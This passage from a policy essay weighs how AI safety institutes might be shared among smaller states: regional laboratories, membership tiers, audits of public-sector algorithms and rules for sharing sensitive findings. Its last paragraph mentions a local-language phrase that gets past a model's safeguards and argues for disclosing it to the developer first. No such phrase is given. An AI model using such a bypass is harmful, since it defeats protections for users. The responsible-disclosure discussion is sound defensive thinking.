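The simplest design is one institute per country. Each institute is close to the ministries that might use its findings, and its government can direct the work to its own needs. But if fifty smaller states each opened a minimal unit, together they would spend between $17 million and $38 million a year and need 250 evaluators, who would be harder to find than the money. Many of the evaluators would be doing the same tests.

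A regional institute would need fewer people. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* proposes one for the whole continent. The institute would test African AI models, study risks in the region, help governments write policy and seek enough computing power to evaluate frontier models. The paper also proposes an early warning system for AI-made disinformation, with tests in more than 25 African languages.

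Smaller states have good reasons to share the work. The paper cites an international index that found evidence of activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability in only 11 of 41 African countries. Africa has less than 1% of the world's supercomputers. If all 55 members of the African Union split the cost of a US$10 million institute equally, each would pay about $182,000 a year, less than the cheapest version of the five-person unit would cost. If only the 11 active countries paid, each would owe about $909,000, more than the most expensive version.

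The proposal names no host country, funder or budget. Its supporters want a yearly African Union forum on AI safety to have an initial mandate of at least ten years, but they suggest no such guarantee for the institute. The record of earlier institutions suggests that the institute needs the guarantee more than the forum does. Governments rarely struggle to keep an annual meeting going, whereas a laboratory that loses its funding for a year loses its staff. Southeast Asia's new network has also secured political approval before any public budget.

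A regional institute would also be further from the people who need its results. A regulator in Lusaka may ignore a finding from a laboratory in Nairobi unless somebody in Lusaka understands it and has to respond. Each country would still need one or two people to understand and respond to findings, and they could be the same people who report incidents.

The network could also have tiers of membership, with the strongest institutes testing unreleased models and others doing local tests or sending reports. Tiers would reflect members' abilities more accurately than the present list does, but governments dislike being placed in the second tier. Dividing the work by job instead of by country would reduce this objection. Singapore might continue to lead work on agents that leak data, while a country with one good team could lead work on its own language. The tests for each job would have to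 be open to anyone, because otherwise the founders would keep the best jobs.

The most ambitious design is a central body with its own evaluators. The September signatories asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI reached certain capability levels. With a central body, developers could negotiate access once instead of fifty times, and smaller states could get evaluation results without recruiting specialists. The test-ban network shows that a central staff can serve countries with very few experts of their own.

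The great weakness of a global oversight network is that it would need the cooperation of the countries where frontier models are made. Schwab and colleagues cite a Chatham House argument that global coordination will remain blocked while great powers compete and private firms hold the data on what models can do. On this view, coordination becomes possible only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only if governments already have institutions to build on. The need for existing institutions is a reason to start with modest ones now.

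The most practical combination is probably a handful of strong institutes for pre-release tests, regional laboratories for shared languages, and a small reporting office in each country. A central body could later take over the pre-release tests if the United States and China allowed it, but the regional laboratories and reporting offices do not have to wait for that.

### Do smaller states gain anything by joining?

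Anton Leicht thinks many AI policy efforts in countries without frontier developers are misdirected. As Schwab and colleagues summarise his argument, governments have repeatedly delayed parts of the EU's AI Act, and enforcing it against frontier developers is politically fragile. No international agreement can bind an American government that sees control of its AI industry as a strategic necessity. Meanwhile, countries without frontier developers bear AI's disruption but capture few of its gains. Leicht concludes that they should concentrate on how people and organisations use AI within their borders.

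Leicht is mostly right about testing before release. If the US government can interrupt Britain's access to unreleased models, a smaller state has little chance of guaranteeing its own access. Even the EU, with a market of about 450 million people, has found it hard to constrain developers.

But checking a chatbot in Kiswahili and reporting an AI-assisted fraud are both ways of governing how people use AI, so a network that helps with them is doing roughly what Leicht recommends. Schwab and colleagues make a similar point about treaties. They think these countries can build the practical machinery that binding rules for frontier developers would need, though they don't expect these countries to write such rules alone.

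The case for joining also depends on whether strict rules in one large market protect everyone else. Schwab and colleagues cite two views. One is that European rules do little for Kenyans, because a company can sell the same model everywhere and change only the paperwork. The other is that the benefits of the EU's code of practice spread, because it requires safeguards in the model itself and building a different model for each market would cost too much. If the second view is right, smaller states already get some protection without joining, and should spend their effort on what Europeans won't check.

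The burden of membership is easy to overlook because it is mostly people's time. Kenya's four contributors translated and labelled hundreds of answers for the joint exercises. If they could have tested a chatbot for a Kenyan ministry instead, Kenya may have lost more than it gained by taking part. A smaller state should therefore ask for something specific in return, such as a visiting engineer, computing time or early warnings.

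### Future dangers and present harms

Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that these institutes look in the wrong place. They could find fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of working AI systems in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia, although researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone.

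The few audits that exist found serious problems. One Latin American government used a system to score 3.9 million children for the risk of abuse or neglect, and auditors found that it mostly detected poverty. They delivered their report in March 2020, and nobody has released it. In Buenos Aires, court-ordered examinations found that police had used a face recognition system to search for more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list, although the law limited the system to people on that list.

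These harms don't require a frontier model, and a test for biological weapons knowledge would not have found them. An institute in a poorer country that ignored such harms would struggle to explain its purpose to citizens.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard think the cause is a lack of paying customers more than a lack of skill. They want development banks, aid agencies and foundations to require an independent audit of every important AI system they fund. Their own organisation, Eticas, carries out such audits and would gain from the rule, but it is still a good idea because it would give a new evaluation unit steady work with deadlines, which most AI safety offices lack. Governments could apply the same rule to their own spending. Brazil's AI plan is worth about $4.25 billion, and a thousandth of that would pay for the five-person unit for five to twelve years.

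Smaller states still have reason to work on frontier dangers. A model that finds flaws in banking software already endangers any country that depends on mobile payments. The same staff could do some of both kinds of work, because checking a welfare algorithm and checking a chatbot both require people who can design a fair test and read the results. But the two would compete for time, so a five-person unit should probably start with the systems its own government uses, where it can get access and somebody has to act on the findings.

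### How much should institutes share?

A wider network would give more people access to sensitive findings. A report that explains how to draw out a model's most dangerous abilities is also a guide for anyone who wants to misuse the model. Developers may stop cooperating with an institute that passes on their secrets.

The risk grows quickly with the number of recipients. Suppose each member has a 2% chance of leaking a document in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak among *n* members is:

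1 − 0.98ⁿ

If each member independently had a 2% chance of leaking shared secrets, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18% with ten members and about 64% with fifty. The 2% is invented, and real leaks may come from the best-known institutes, which hold more secrets and attract more spies. But the risk grows with each new member, so a network that shares everything equally would have to stay small.

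Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, suggests sorting information before sharing it. An institute asks whether a document contains a company's secrets, and whether a leak could help someone build a more capable model or misuse an existing one. The answers produce three groups:

| Sharing rule | Examples |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Evaluation standards and software, definitions of an AI incident, lessons about running an institute |
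| Decide case by case | Detailed test methods, forecasts of what models will be able to do, results after a model's release |
| Withhold from the full network | Results before release, access to unreleased models, company secrets, detailed reports of cyberattacks on developers |

The first group covers most of what a smaller state needs to check local behaviour and report incidents. So the fear of leaks is a good reason not to give fifty countries access to unreleased models, but a weak reason to keep them out of the network.

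Warnings are harder to share. If the British institute learned that an unreleased model could break into a common payment system, Kenya's central bank would want to know before the release. Thurnherr would restrict pre-release results to a small group, although less detailed versions of some sensitive reports might be safe to share. An institute could tell the bank which software to update without explaining how the model found the flaw. Cybersecurity teams already exchange such warnings, which is another reason to place incident reporting with one of them.

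Sharing less hurts the large institutes too. Thurnherr warns that if members avoid all duplication, they may end up with a single way of testing whose mistakes nobody would notice. Kenya's annotators found errors in the automatic scoring of Kiswahili answers that no one in London was likely to catch.

Smaller states will eventually have secrets of their own to protect. If a team discovers a phrase in Kiswahili or Polish that gets past a popular model's safeguards, criminals could use it, so the team should tell the developer first and publish later, as security researchers usually do. The team needs a contact at the company who will answer, and a small team is more likely to get one if the network negotiates a single reporting channel for all its members.
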